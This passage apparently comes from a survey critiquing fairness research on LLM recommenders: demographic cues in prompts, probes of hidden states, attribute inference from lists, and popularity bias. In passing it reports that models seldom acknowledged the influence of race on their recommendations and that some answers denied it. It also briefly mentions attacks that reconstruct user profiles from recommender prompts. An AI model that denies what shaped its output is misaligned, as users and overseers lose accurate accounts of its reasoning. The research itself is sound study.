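The "female" list shares two films with the neutral one, an overlap of 2/8, or 0.25. The combined list shares three, an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43, so it looks less worrying on the ordinary test. The preference test reverses the order, because the "female" list keeps both hits and scores 2/2, or 1, while the combined list has none and scores 0/2, or 0.

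However, the preference score does not quite measure what Deldjoo and Di Noia say they care about. It still rewards similarity to the neutral list, though only among the items the user liked. Suppose the user liked four films, and the neutral list contains two of them while the list with the cue contains the other two. Both lists fit the user equally well, yet the score is 0. Comparing the accuracy of the two lists, for instance by NDCG, would be closer to the stated aim.

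### What CFaiRLLM found for films and music

The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, with 150 users each from MovieLens 1M and the music data set LastFM-1K. A typical user's film record is too long for the prompt, so Deldjoo and Di Noia chose ten films from it in three ways: at random, by highest rating, and by most recent date. The table gives the lowest and highest group averages for films, and the gap between them.

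| Attribute | Films in the prompt | Ordinary overlap | Gap | Preference score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Random | 0.167–0.168 | 0.001 | 0.010–0.031 | 0.021 |
| Gender | Top-rated | 0.613–0.676 | 0.064 | 0.053–0.068 | 0.015 |
| Gender | Recent | 0.592–0.634 | 0.042 | 0.038–0.046 | 0.009 |
| Age | Random | 0.142–0.185 | 0.043 | 0.018–0.023 | 0.005 |
| Age | Top-rated | 0.577–0.657 | 0.079 | 0.048–0.092 | 0.044 |
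| Age | Recent | 0.592–0.656 | 0.064 | 0.036–0.066 | 0.030 |
| Gender and age | Random | 0.097–0.205 | 0.108 | 0.000–0.034 | 0.034 |
| Gender and age | Top-rated | 0.473–0.602 | 0.129 | 0.013–0.106 | 0.094 |
| Gender and age | Recent | 0.462–0.607 | 0.144 | 0.016–0.083 | 0.067 |

Deldjoo and Di Noia conclude that preference alignment gives fairer results, with gaps "consistently 3 to 10 times lower", but their figures don't support this. The preference gap is at least three times lower than the overlap gap in four of the table's nine rows, and in the first row it is 21 times higher. The preference scores are also tiny, which leaves little room for a gap. Relative to the best-served group, the preference gap is larger than the overlap gap in eight of the nine rows. For age with top-rated films, it is 48% against 12%. Both halves of the table also describe the same lists, so a smaller gap under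 a different score can't show that the recommender became fairer.

How the researchers sampled the history made a large difference. With ten random films in the prompt, the list with the cue shared little with the neutral list, whichever group the prompt named. The gap for gender is therefore almost zero. This is the same flaw as in SNSR, which makes a model look fair when its lists all move equally far from the neutral list. The overlap may be low because the random draw differed between the two prompts, in which case the cue was not the only thing that changed. Deldjoo and Di Noia also tested 5, 10 and 15 films, but the number mattered less than how they chose the films.

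Another problem is that one of the detailed templates with a cue asks the model to recommend films "taking into account the user's sensitive attribute". A model that follows this instruction will change its list, so the change is weak evidence of what it would do if the user merely mentioned being a woman. By contrast, Gan and Dong added only the factual sentence, with no instruction to emphasise identity.

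Combining attributes produced the largest gaps, which Deldjoo and Di Noia take as evidence that "young adult female" prompts stronger stereotypes than "female". This is plausible, but most of the increase probably comes from dividing the same users into smaller groups. Women's average always lies between the averages of teenage, young and older women, so splitting the groups can only widen the range or leave it unchanged. The appendix reports the preference gap across the six combined groups even for prompts that mentioned only one attribute. With top-rated films, the gap was 0.074 when the prompt mentioned only gender, 0.088 when it mentioned only age and 0.094 when it mentioned both.

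The groups are also very small. The published averages are consistent with a sample of 109 men and 41 women, including only 7 teenage girls and 8 adult women. The 0.094 gap is between the teenage girls and the adult women. An average of 0.0125 over eight women would result if one scored 0.1 and the other seven scored zero.

The music results appear only as charts. Gaps were generally larger on LastFM than on MovieLens for both models, and Deldjoo and Di Noia suggest that musical taste is harder to infer from a short history, which leaves more room for stereotypes. GPT-4o mini generally had smaller preference gaps than GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5 looked fairer when measured by ordinary overlap.

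### Does the attribute make the list more accurate?

If a cue helps the model to personalise, lists made with the cue should contain more of what users liked than lists made without it. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving four open models from 2024 each user's history, with and without three true facts about the user. The facts were gender, age and occupation for films; gender, age and country for music; and degree, subject and years of experience for jobs. The tests covered 620 film viewers, 16,611 music listeners and 523 job seekers, and the models recommended ten items without a candidate pool to choose from.

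Each cell shows NDCG without the attributes, then with them. A group consists of users who share all three attributes, and "Worst-off" is the average for the lowest-scoring quarter of groups.

| Model | Films, all | Films, worst-off | Jobs, all | Music, all | Music, worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 0.231 → 0.215 | 0.166 → 0.137 | 0.041 → 0.025 | 0.462 → 0.463 | 0.240 → 0.273 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.140 → 0.148 | 0.086 → 0.108 | 0.024 → 0.012 | 0.406 → 0.415 | 0.264 → 0.265 |
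| Ministral 8B | 0.200 → 0.208 | 0.059 → 0.107 | 0.050 → 0.036 | 0.310 → 0.208 | 0.107 → 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.207 → 0.221 | 0.068 → 0.091 | 0.050 → 0.048 | 0.241 → 0.198 | 0.090 → 0.043 |

Accuracy rose in 5 of the 12 comparisons and fell in 7. No gain exceeded 0.014, while Ministral's music score fell by a third. Apart from that case, Rampisela and colleagues describe the two kinds of prompt as generally comparable, which fits the earlier prediction that a demographic fact adds little once the model has a user's history. The best film lists came from GLM without the attributes. The job results are the most surprising, because a degree subject and years of experience should help in recommending jobs, yet accuracy fell for all four models. However, job accuracy was already very low because the job titles are specific and messy, so small differences there don't mean much.

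The worst-off film groups gained 0.02 to 0.05 with three of the four models. This favours using attributes, since it suggests they helped where the history served people worst. But the film viewers form 12 groups, one with only two members, so each worst-off figure depends on three groups, which may differ with and without the attributes. For music, the worst-off groups gained with GLM, hardly changed with Llama, and lost about half their accuracy with the other two models.

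The newest evidence comes from *FAIDER* (2026), a method that makes a model's choices depend less on the sensitive attribute. In tests on films and Amazon products with Qwen3-8B and one other model, one version sometimes found slightly more of the items users liked than the unmodified model did. The researchers infer that the unmodified model had been choosing stereotypical items that users didn't want. On MovieLens, however, the same version found fewer liked films than the unmodified model.

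Recommendations that fit a description of the user more closely may also be less fair. *PerFairX* (Sah, 2025) added personality traits to the prompts of ChatGPT and DeepSeek and found that the lists matched those traits better but could differ more across demographic groups. A list that matches a personality profile may not match the person's tastes, so this doesn't settle whether the users were better off.

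### When there is no record of what the user wanted

Recommendations for many important choices can't be checked against the user's own ratings. A high-school student asking about universities, for example, hasn't attended several and rated them. Kantharuban and colleagues therefore assessed university and neighbourhood recommendations by the share of people of the user's own race in the recommended places.

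This share rose most when users stated their race, but a phrase such as "keep in mind, I am Black" reads as a request, so the response may be what the user wanted. Users who only mentioned an organisation that serves Black communities gave no sign that race should matter, but the models adjusted their lists anyway. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that cues such as names and jobs shaped career suggestions, and note that commercial models refuse some openly demographic questions, such as which careers suit a woman. A helpful assistant would do roughly the reverse, using what people deliberately tell it and ignoring what it has only guessed.

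The explanations also changed. For users with the same worries about cost who differed only in dialect, the models emphasised in-state tuition more for Asian users, lenient admissions more for Hispanic users and part-time work more for Black users.

Even when users wanted the model to consider race, its recommendations often stereotyped them. The neighbourhoods Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the Black population of New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, while those Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended contained over half. A model that recommends the same few places to nearly every Black user is responding to their race and little else about them.

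Leaving race out does not make the recommendations neutral, because White users got similar recommendations whether or not they stated their race, while others had to state theirs to get lists closer to their own group. The researchers treat a lower share of the user's own group as poorer service. But the requests were synthetic, so no real user said whether they wanted to live or study among people of their own race. The experiment shows that identity changed the recommendations, but it does not show who benefited.

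Kantharuban and colleagues respond to this uncertainty by calling for transparency and user control, but the models were not transparent. When the cue was only implied, at most 7.7% of follow-up answers acknowledged the influence of race. These acknowledgements did coincide with the largest effects. The neighbourhoods Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended to Black users were 46.8% Black on average when its answer acknowledged the influence and 17.8% when its answer denied it. A model's answer to such a question is newly generated text, not a record of its reasons, so a platform that wants reliable disclosure would have to run the request again without the cue and show the user the difference.

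Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026) argue in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* that competent judgement often depends on identity, so rules should govern when and how a system uses it. Current models are not good at judging this. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested models that take speech as input and found that those that stereotyped less by gender also personalised less when users asked for it. Stating the speaker's demographics in the prompt improved personalisation but also increased stereotyping.

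### Problems with using past tastes as the standard

The preference test assumes that the record reveals what people like, but people can only rate what they have come across. Suppose a woman would enjoy five romances and five action films, but friends, posters and earlier recommenders have led her to all the romances and only one of the action films. A list of the five romances then scores five hits and a list of the five action films scores one, although she would enjoy both equally. The test therefore favours the stereotype that shaped her record. The problem is worse with job data, because people apply for vacancies they have seen and think they have a chance of getting. Recommenders also add to the record each time somebody uses them, and Pagan and colleagues note that such feedback could either strengthen or weaken demographic patterns.

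The defence of testing recommendations against users' past records is that even an incomplete record of what someone enjoyed is better evidence about them than a guess from their gender. If past exposure followed stereotypes, the record should also make a demographic cue look more useful than it is. So when the cue still fails to improve accuracy, as in most of the Copenhagen comparisons, the result is harder to dismiss. Researchers could get better evidence by showing users a random selection of items, or by asking them to judge lists made with and without the cue, without telling them which is which.

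A second objection is that the models' training data may have included the answers. In *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) prompted models to act as the MovieLens 1M dataset, gave them a few examples, and asked for the entry matching an ID number. GPT-4o returned 80.8% of the film titles, 16.5% of the user profiles and 9.4% of the users' next films. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the Copenhagen tests, the figures were 3.7%, 13.6% and 3.8%. The profile figures look suspicious because Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, returned 11.0% of the profiles but only 1.9% of the titles, although a profile includes a postcode that is hard to guess.

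In the same study, the user had liked the first film GPT-4o recommended 28.0% of the time, compared with 4.1% for the best conventional method. Memorised data may explain part of this lead, particularly since the prompt included the user's ID number. But larger models are also better at most tasks, and Llama 3.3 70B recommended more accurately than Llama 3.1 70B even though it recalled less of the data on all three counts.

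A gain from adding "female" could come from memorisation. A model that had memorised the table of users and their ratings could use a user's true gender to narrow down whose history it was reading. Comparing the same user's lists with and without the cue removes whatever memory contributes to both, and neither *CFaiRLLM* nor the Copenhagen prompts gave an ID number. These points reduce the concern, but memory could also hide an effect, because the cue would not improve the recommendations of a model that already recalls the user's next films.

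Exposure to test data does not always inflate scores. In *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Vicuna-7B on a mixture containing a tenth of the target data and much more from six unrelated data sets, then built seven recommenders on the clean and contaminated versions. Contamination raised accuracy in 6 of 14 comparisons and lowered it in 8, with changes from −12.5% to +7.0%. It also reversed the order of two methods on Amazon books. The safest remedy is to test on private or recent records that no model could have read, and the MovieLens results need that check before anyone relies on small differences.

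The third objection is that equal averages can hide unequal treatment. *Individual fairness* is the requirement that similar people receive similar treatment, as *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022) defines it, and a recommender can satisfy group fairness without it. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, measures both with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same score and approaches 1 when one person has everything. For $N$ scores $x_1$ to $x_N$, it compares every score with every other:

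$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{k} |x_i - x_k|}{2N\sum_{i} x_i}$$

In one example, a group of 11 users had an average NDCG of 0.546 and a group of 901 had 0.471. The index between the two groups is (0.546 − 0.471) / (2 × 1.017), or 0.037, which looks very fair, but the index across all 912 individuals is 0.446. The difference between the group and individual indices was larger for GLM-4 9B on films, at 0.130 between groups and 0.705 between individuals.

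The individual figure needs careful interpretation, however, because a Gini index can't be lower than the share of people who score zero. In the film test, 62% of users got no film they went on to like, so the index must be at least 0.62. Most of the inequality between individuals therefore reflects how hard it is to include any of a person's few recorded films in ten recommendations, and it would exist even in a recommender that had no information about gender. Rampisela and colleagues found that inequality between groups generally rose as they divided users by more attributes, but inequality within groups stayed larger. Combining attributes therefore reveals some of the inequality that broad averages hide, but it also creates the tiny groups that undermine *CFaiRLLM*'s comparisons.

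Group averages are most misleading for users who don't fit the stereotype. If "I am a woman" gives romance fans better lists and science fiction fans worse ones by the same amount, and the two are equally common among women, women's average accuracy doesn't change, so a group test misses the harm to science fiction fans. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), a study of how models adapt to people's values, found newer models flattening individual differences in a similar way. With a demographic profile in the prompt, GPT-5.1 had a homogenisation rate of 80.8%, against 28.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Real conversation history partly offset the effect, and the study recommends judging personalisation by how well it preserves individual differences.

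For recommendations, that means scoring each user $u$ twice:

$$\Delta_u = \mathrm{NDCG}_u(\text{with cue}) - \mathrm{NDCG}_u(\text{neutral})$$

The average of $\Delta_u$ over a group is the cue's net benefit to its members, and the share of users with a negative value is the share the cue made worse off. Because a single pair of lists can differ by chance, each user would need several lists of each kind. The main tables in *CFaiRLLM* and the Copenhagen study report group averages and inequality scores, so they don't show whether a cue helps most women a little or helps some and harms others.

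## Demographic information inside the model and in the finished list

Demographic leakage can appear in a model's internal state or in the finished list. Outsiders can read the internal state only if the model is open, but anyone who sees a user's screen can read the list.

### How a probe reads the internal state

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which also reflects the tokens before it. A probe tries to predict an attribute from those numbers. To train one for gender, researchers run the model on prompts from users whose gender they know and save each user's hidden state, often at the last token of the prompt. They leave the model itself unchanged and fit the probe on some of the users. In the simplest version, a linear probe, each number in the state $h$ gets a weight, and a function $\sigma$ turns the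 weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{woman} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

They then test the probe on the remaining users. The usual score is AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score than a randomly chosen man. If it scores two women 0.9 and 0.4, and three men 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the woman scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. AUC suits a dataset like MovieLens 1M, where 72% of users are men, because a classifier that always answers "man" would be right 72% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5.

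### Attributes that nobody gave the model

*UP5* (Hua, Ge and colleagues, 2023) probed P5, a 2022 system that handles several recommendation tasks as text. The researchers trained P5 on MovieLens 1M and on a set of insurance purchases, with prompts that identified users and items only by number, such as "User_10 has watched movies 136, 798, 2778". They did not give P5 anyone's gender or age, so any trace of either had to come from what people watched or bought.

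The researchers tried to extract the attributes in three ways. They asked P5 directly, for example "What is the gender of user_10?", with as many worked examples from other users as would fit. They also trained a "soft prompt", a set of numbers that takes the place of a question's words, to draw out the right answer from the unchanged model. Finally, they trained a seven-layer classifier on the hidden states of the tokens that name the user. These are the AUC scores:

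| Method | Gender (films) | Age (films) | Occupation (films) | Marital status (insurance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Soft prompt | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Classifier | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

Asking P5 directly for a user's attributes worked no better than guessing, probably because it had learned from numbers rather than questions in English. Hua and colleagues consider this an advantage because a casual user can't extract the attributes. But a model's failure to answer is weak evidence that its hidden states lack that information. No method recovered gender from the insurance data.

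Conventional recommenders also leak demographic information. On films, all four in the same study leaked more than P5. SASRec, which predicts the next item in a sequence, scored 0.92 for both gender and age, and a simple matrix factorisation model scored 0.80 and 0.82.

### The Counterfactual Leakage Gap

Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, reduce a set of probe results to one number. For an attribute with $m$ values, they train a two-layer probe, compute the AUC for each value against all the others, and average the distances from 0.5:

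$$\Delta_{\mathrm{CL}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\mathrm{AUC}_i - 0.5\big|$$

The gap is 0 if the probe can only guess and 0.5 if it is always right. Cui and colleagues report it in percentage points for a recommender they fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 1B:

| Task | Gender | Age | Occupation | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, history in the prompt | 21.9 | 19.1 | 12.4 | – |
| Films, no history in the prompt | 29.8 | 18.4 | 11.0 | – |
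| Insurance, no history in the prompt | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 11.2 |

A gender gap of 21.9 points corresponds to an AUC of about 0.72, close to the 0.75 for P5. The formula averages absolute distances, so chance errors do not cancel and could inflate the figure of 12.4 for the 21 occupations. But projecting the occupation signal out of the hidden state reduced the same measure to 1.7, so chance explains little of the 12.4.

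Gender was easier to read from the model when the prompt contained only a user number and a list of candidate films, with no viewing history. The model must therefore have associated gender with the user during fine-tuning. However, this recommender's framework also combines the language model with representations from a conventional recommender, so the signal may not come from the language model.

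Despite its name, the measure isn't counterfactual, because it doesn't involve changing a user's gender and checking whether the list changes. Cui and colleagues nevertheless interpret a high gap as bias in the recommendations. They reason that a hidden state with no information about gender can't produce lists that depend on gender. That is sound if the list depends on nothing else that reveals gender, but a hidden state that contains information about gender doesn't necessarily produce biased lists.

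### Why a readable attribute may play no part in the list

A probe could guess a user's gender from a recommender's hidden state even if the model had no separate representation of gender. For example, a recommender might respond only to taste, giving action films to people who have watched them. If men watched more action films, the probe could guess gender from whatever part of the hidden state records a liking for action.

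Viewing records alone reveal a lot about users' demographics. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2025) first surveyed 630 people, most of them students or teachers, about 21 film genres. With other genres held constant, people who strongly liked action films had 5.4 times the odds of being men as people who didn't like them at all. Strongly liking family films was associated with 6.7 times the odds of being a woman, though the margin of error ran from 1.3 to 33.

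A logistic regression inferring gender from MovieLens 1M ratings alone reached an AUC of 0.86. Adding counts of each user's stereotypically male and female films raised it to 0.87, a gain smaller than the variation between test rounds. On Yahoo!Movie, where users had rated about 27 films on average against 166 on MovieLens, adding the counts raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.83. As with demographic cues in prompts, the stereotype counts added less when users had longer rating histories.

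The ratings thus reveal gender better than P5's hidden state did, and P5 need not have formed a concept of gender to produce its result. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes are better evidence of such a concept, because they were trained on people who stated their gender and then also worked on first names. But they don't show that the model uses the concept to choose films. To establish that, researchers have to alter the hidden state and see how the list changes. When Lu and colleagues suppressed the gender direction in two Qwen models, the hidden states for women and men became more alike, but their lists became less alike.

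A low AUC isn't conclusive either, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a non-linear form. Cui and colleagues use a two-layer probe for this reason.

### FairGap: measuring the list and the state together

Lu and colleagues built a benchmark, FairGap, that measures how much an identity cue changes both the recommended list and the model's hidden state for the same user. It covers films from MovieLens, books from Goodreads and computer games from Steam. Each prompt contains up to 20 items the user liked, a summary of the user's genres and a request for ten titles. A program checks that the two prompts in each pair differ only in one sentence, which states that the user is a woman or a man, in their 20s or their 50s, or Black or white. The model always picks its most probable next token, so repeating a prompt should give the same list.

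The benchmark produces three numbers:

- **Output shift** is the distance between the two lists, based on rank-biased overlap.
- **Internal shift** is the distance between the two hidden states at the last token of the prompt.
- **Alignment** is the rank correlation between the two shifts across users. It is high if the users whose hidden states moved most also had the lists that changed most.

For the internal shift, the researchers read the hidden state at four depths $\ell$: a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, and at its end. At each depth they measure the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two states, $h^a_\ell$ and $h^b_\ell$. They then take a weighted average:

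$$d_{\text{in}} = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,\big(1 - \cos(h^a_\ell, h^b_\ell)\big), \qquad w_\ell = \frac{\max(\mathrm{AUC}_\ell - 0.5,\ 0)}{\sum_k \max(\mathrm{AUC}_k - 0.5,\ 0)}$$

The weights come from linear probes trained on a separate set of users. If the probes scored 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 at the four depths, the weights would be 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. A change therefore counts for more at depths where the attribute is easier to detect.

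Finally, FairGap sorts users into four cases, with a cut-off for each shift that the software chooses from the data:

| List | Hidden state | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a lot | Changes little | A small internal difference is enough to produce different recommendations |
| Changes a lot | Changes a lot | The cue affects both |
| Changes little | Changes little | Stable on both measures |
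| Changes little | Changes a lot | Comparing lists would miss the effect of the cue |

### What the benchmark found

The tests covered six open models: Gemma, Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B, Qwen 32B, Llama 8B and Dolphin 34B. The paper calls them six families, although two are Qwen, and it lists Gemma as a 7-billion-parameter model in one table and a 2-billion-parameter model in another. Across the 54 combinations of six models, three domains and three attributes, the average output shift was between 0.40 and 0.98 in 48. Five of the six lower values came from the Qwen models, as low as 0.07 for Qwen 7B when the cue was race and the items were games. Books had the largest shifts, averaging 0.68 for gender, 0.82 for age and 0.84 for race.

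Part of this reflects how the cue is worded. With Llama on films, the output shift was 0.62 between "in their 20s" and "in their 50s" and 0.47 between "a 25-year-old" and "a 55-year-old", although the age difference is the same.

Internal shifts were far smaller than output shifts, though the two can't be compared directly because their scales measure different things. On films, internal shifts averaged 0.006 for gender, 0.009 for age and 0.023 for race, and on books they never exceeded 0.002. They generally grew with depth, and the average for race on films rose from 0.00009 a quarter of the way through the models to 0.074 at the end. Llama's results on films are identical for gender and race at all four depths, so one set of these figures contains an error.

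The internal and output shifts were only weakly correlated. The average correlation across models was between 0.04 and 0.22, depending on the domain and attribute, and single results ranged from −0.15 to 0.38. According to the paper's abstract, the correlation "rarely exceeds 0.22", but it did in 10 of the 54 combinations. Even at 0.22, internal shift accounts for only about 5% of the variation in users' output-shift ranks.

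Lu and colleagues conclude that comparing lists isn't enough to judge fairness. The weak correlation has less worrying explanations. A tiny internal change can alter the first pick, and with it the rest of the list. One Llama user got completely different lists for the two age cues, with an internal shift of only 0.003. Without a harmless rewording for comparison, FairGap can't show how many of these changes identity caused. The last token of the prompt also directly determines only the first token of the answer, while the output shift depends on all ten titles.

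The correlation also depends on where the researchers read the hidden state. When Llama recommended films, the correlation for gender was 0.06 using the last token, 0.18 averaging over the whole prompt, and −0.24 averaging over the words of the cue. The internal shift was 0.04 at the cue but 0.00005 over the whole prompt. Lu and colleagues accept that their result may reflect how they read the hidden state more than the model itself.

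FairGap also measures how well each list matches the genres in the user's history, on a scale from 0 to 1. This match differed by 0.03 to 0.31 on average between the two versions of a prompt. These figures are absolute differences, so they don't show which group got the worse match.

### When the list stays stable but the state moves

Lu and colleagues are most concerned about the fourth case, in which users have similar lists but different hidden states, which they call "silent internal bias". In the age test, one Llama user had an output shift of only 0.11 but an internal shift of 0.024, eight times the internal shift of the user whose lists had nothing in common. In the three combinations for which the paper gives detailed shares, the fourth case covered 20% of users (Llama, films, gender), 33% (Qwen 7B, books, race) and 19% (Mistral, games, age).

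These shares are what the weak correlation implies, and they don't identify a distinct group of users. The fourth case always has members because the software rejects any pair of cut-offs that leaves one of the four cases empty. "Large" also means large for that model and attribute, so a large internal shift on books can still be tiny. As a check, the researchers split Llama's film users at the median of each shift, which put 23% in the fourth case, where two unrelated measures would put 25%. Using the top quarter instead put 18.4% there, against an expected 18.75%.

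Some change in the model's internal state is also unavoidable, because a model that reads "The user is a woman" has to represent the sentence somehow. If the ten recommendations stay the same, the model may have encoded the user's gender and correctly given it no weight.

Demographic information that doesn't change the current list could still affect later answers. For example, a film that rises to twelfth place doesn't appear in a list of ten but would appear in a list of 20. Similarly, in the conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested, stereotypes appeared mainly in answers to indirect questions. A stable list is therefore weaker evidence about the next request than about the current one. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether users in the fourth case got more divergent recommendations when the request changed, which would show whether the internal shift predicts later differences.

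### Guessing a user's attributes from the list

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, studied what someone could learn about a user from the recommendations alone. They considered four kinds of observer, all of whom know the attributes of some other users and train a classifier on those users' lists. One sees only the item numbers on each list. Another works for the platform and has the recommender's internal representations of the items. A third can look up the items' titles, and a fourth also has other users' interaction records.

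For the last two, Zhang and Liu built a system called RAPI. It represents each title with the language model BERT and extends a list of 20 items to 50 by adding similar ones. If it has interaction records, it can also imitate the original recommender. A classifier then learns how much weight to give each item.

These are the best accuracies on MovieLens 1M, next to the share of users in each attribute's most common class, which is men for gender, 25 to 34 for age and students for occupation.

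| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest class | From item numbers alone | Best result, with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 classes) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Age (7 classes) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Occupation (21 classes) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Guesses based on the lists alone were no more accurate than always guessing the most common class. The best results required the attributes and viewing records of 90% of the other users, and beat that simple guess by 5 to 12 percentage points. The leak is real, but smaller than the 0.76 accuracy for gender suggests. Accuracy can also hide some signal when the classes are unequal. Zhang and Liu report an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.64 for gender from item numbers alone. If this is the average for men and women, always guessing "man" would score only 0.42, so the lists do carry some information about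 gender.

The genre mix may matter more than the individual titles for predicting a user's gender. In one case, replacing some items with others from the same category lowered the accuracy of gender prediction only from 0.752 to 0.749.

The lists came from LightGCN, a conventional recommender that learns from the network of users and items, not from a language model. One further test used FairMI, a recommender that removes private information from its internal representations. With FairMI, the accuracy of demographic predictions from item numbers fell from 0.71 to 0.57, but the best result fell only from 0.76 to 0.74. An observer with enough outside data can therefore still recover much of the information that FairMI is meant to hide.

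LLM recommenders create an additional risk because their prompts may contain the user's profile. *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (2025) describes attacks that reconstruct the prompts of two such systems, TALLRec and CoLLM, and match the profile information at rates of 83.3% to 87.0%.

Being able to predict a demographic attribute from a recommendation list proves that the model used the attribute in some experiments but not in others. LightGCN never receives anyone's gender, so its lists can reveal gender only through viewing records. In the name experiments by Xu and colleagues, only the name changed, so anything their classifier detected in the rankings had to come from the names. A test of real users could separate the two sources by predicting gender from lists made with a gender cue and from neutral lists for the same people. Any extra accuracy with the cue would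 be leakage that it added to what the users' tastes already revealed.

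## Which items and providers are recommended too often or too rarely

Recommendation lists also distribute attention among films, products and the people behind them. To measure item-side fairness, researchers group items by traits such as popularity, genre, country of origin or provider, then compare each group's share of the recommendations with a baseline share.

### Comparing a group's share with its past share

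Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Item-side Fairness of Large Language Model-based Recommendation System*, take the baseline from what users chose in the past. For a group of items $G$, $\mathrm{GP}(G)$ is its share of all recommendations and $\mathrm{GH}(G)$ is its share of all items in users' histories. The difference is the group unfairness:

$$\mathrm{GU}(G) = \mathrm{GP}(G) - \mathrm{GH}(G)$$

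A positive value means the recommender has amplified the group's share. Two scores summarise the result across all the groups $\mathcal{G}$. MGU is the average size of the differences, ignoring their sign, and DGU is the distance between the highest and the lowest:

$$\mathrm{MGU} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}}|\mathrm{GU}(G)|, \qquad \mathrm{DGU} = \max_{G}\mathrm{GU}(G) - \min_{G}\mathrm{GU}(G)$$

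As an invented example, suppose a service sorts its films into three equal groups by popularity.

| Films | Share of catalogue | Share of past viewing | Share of recommendations | GU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 33% | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| Middling | 33% | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| Obscure | 33% | 10% | 5% | −5 points |

MGU is 10 points and DGU is 25. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Popular films' share of recommendations is 15 points above their share of past viewing but 42 points above their share of the catalogue. A recommender that copied past viewing exactly would have a GU of zero for every group, even though a third of the films would get a tenth of the recommendations.

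Rampisela favours a third baseline, in which exposure is proportional to an item's relevance to users. Recommending niche films to everyone would even out exposure, but many users would get films that don't suit them. Past viewing is only a rough measure of relevance, because earlier recommendations influenced what people watched. GP also gives first and twentieth place equal weight, although the film in first place gets more attention.

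### A fine-tuned model compared with a conventional one

Jiang and colleagues appear to have made the first systematic study of item-side fairness in an LLM recommender. They tested BIGRec, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned to write the title of the next item a user will choose. Software then recommends the catalogue titles closest in meaning to what the model wrote. They compared BIGRec with SASRec, a conventional recommender, on MovieLens 1M and a set of Steam game reviews, with items sorted into five equal groups by popularity. The table gives MGU in percentage points for lists of different lengths.

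| Data and system | 1 item | 5 items | 10 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, SASRec | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Films, BIGRec | 10.4 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Games, SASRec | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Games, BIGRec | 4.1 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 9.0 |

The language model did much worse on its first choice. Only the most popular group gained at that position. Because the five differences add up to zero, that group's excess is half the sum of the differences' absolute values, or about 26 points for films and 10 for games.

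The pattern changes on longer lists because the model chooses only the first title. The software fills the other places with titles that resemble it, whether or not anyone has watched or played them. For films, this corrected the skew enough to make BIGRec fairer than SASRec at 10 and 20 items. For games, it overcorrected and gave the popular group less than its past share. The paper's statement that BIGRec consistently recommends more popular items than SASRec therefore holds for the first place but not for longer lists of games. When the model proposed several titles itself, using a search that keeps the most probable ones, the gaps widened in every comparison except popularity on Steam.

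Differences between genres were smaller. At the first position, MGU for film genres was 0.7 points for BIGRec and 0.5 for SASRec. BIGRec mostly recommended genres too often when they were already common in users' histories, but it also recommended some rare genres more often than their past share, which popularity can't explain.

To find the source of this imbalance, Jiang and colleagues deleted five genres from the fine-tuning data, including comedy and crime, and retrained the model. It still occasionally recommended films from them, such as the comedy *The Mighty Ducks*, which it could only have known from pre-training. These recommendations were rare, so the fine-tuning data evidently has more influence on how often a genre appears. The test shows that pre-training supplies titles, but not how much it tilts the balance between genres when the fine-tuning data covers all of them. The researchers'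 two remedies, reweighting the training examples and reranking the finished list, mostly address the part of the imbalance that comes from the fine-tuning data.

### Do language models favour popular items more?

Language models are trained on far more text about famous films than about obscure ones, so one might expect them to recommend blockbusters to everyone. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*. They count a recommender as biased only if it recommends films that are more popular than those the user tends to watch, so recommending blockbusters to someone who likes them does not count as bias.

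Their measure uses the number of ratings $\phi(a)$ that each film $a$ has received. It subtracts the average logarithm for the films in the user's history $p_u$ from the average logarithm for the recommended films $p_r$:

$$\Delta M = \frac{1}{|p_r|}\sum_{a \in p_r}\log\phi(a) - \frac{1}{|p_u|}\sum_{a \in p_u}\log\phi(a)$$

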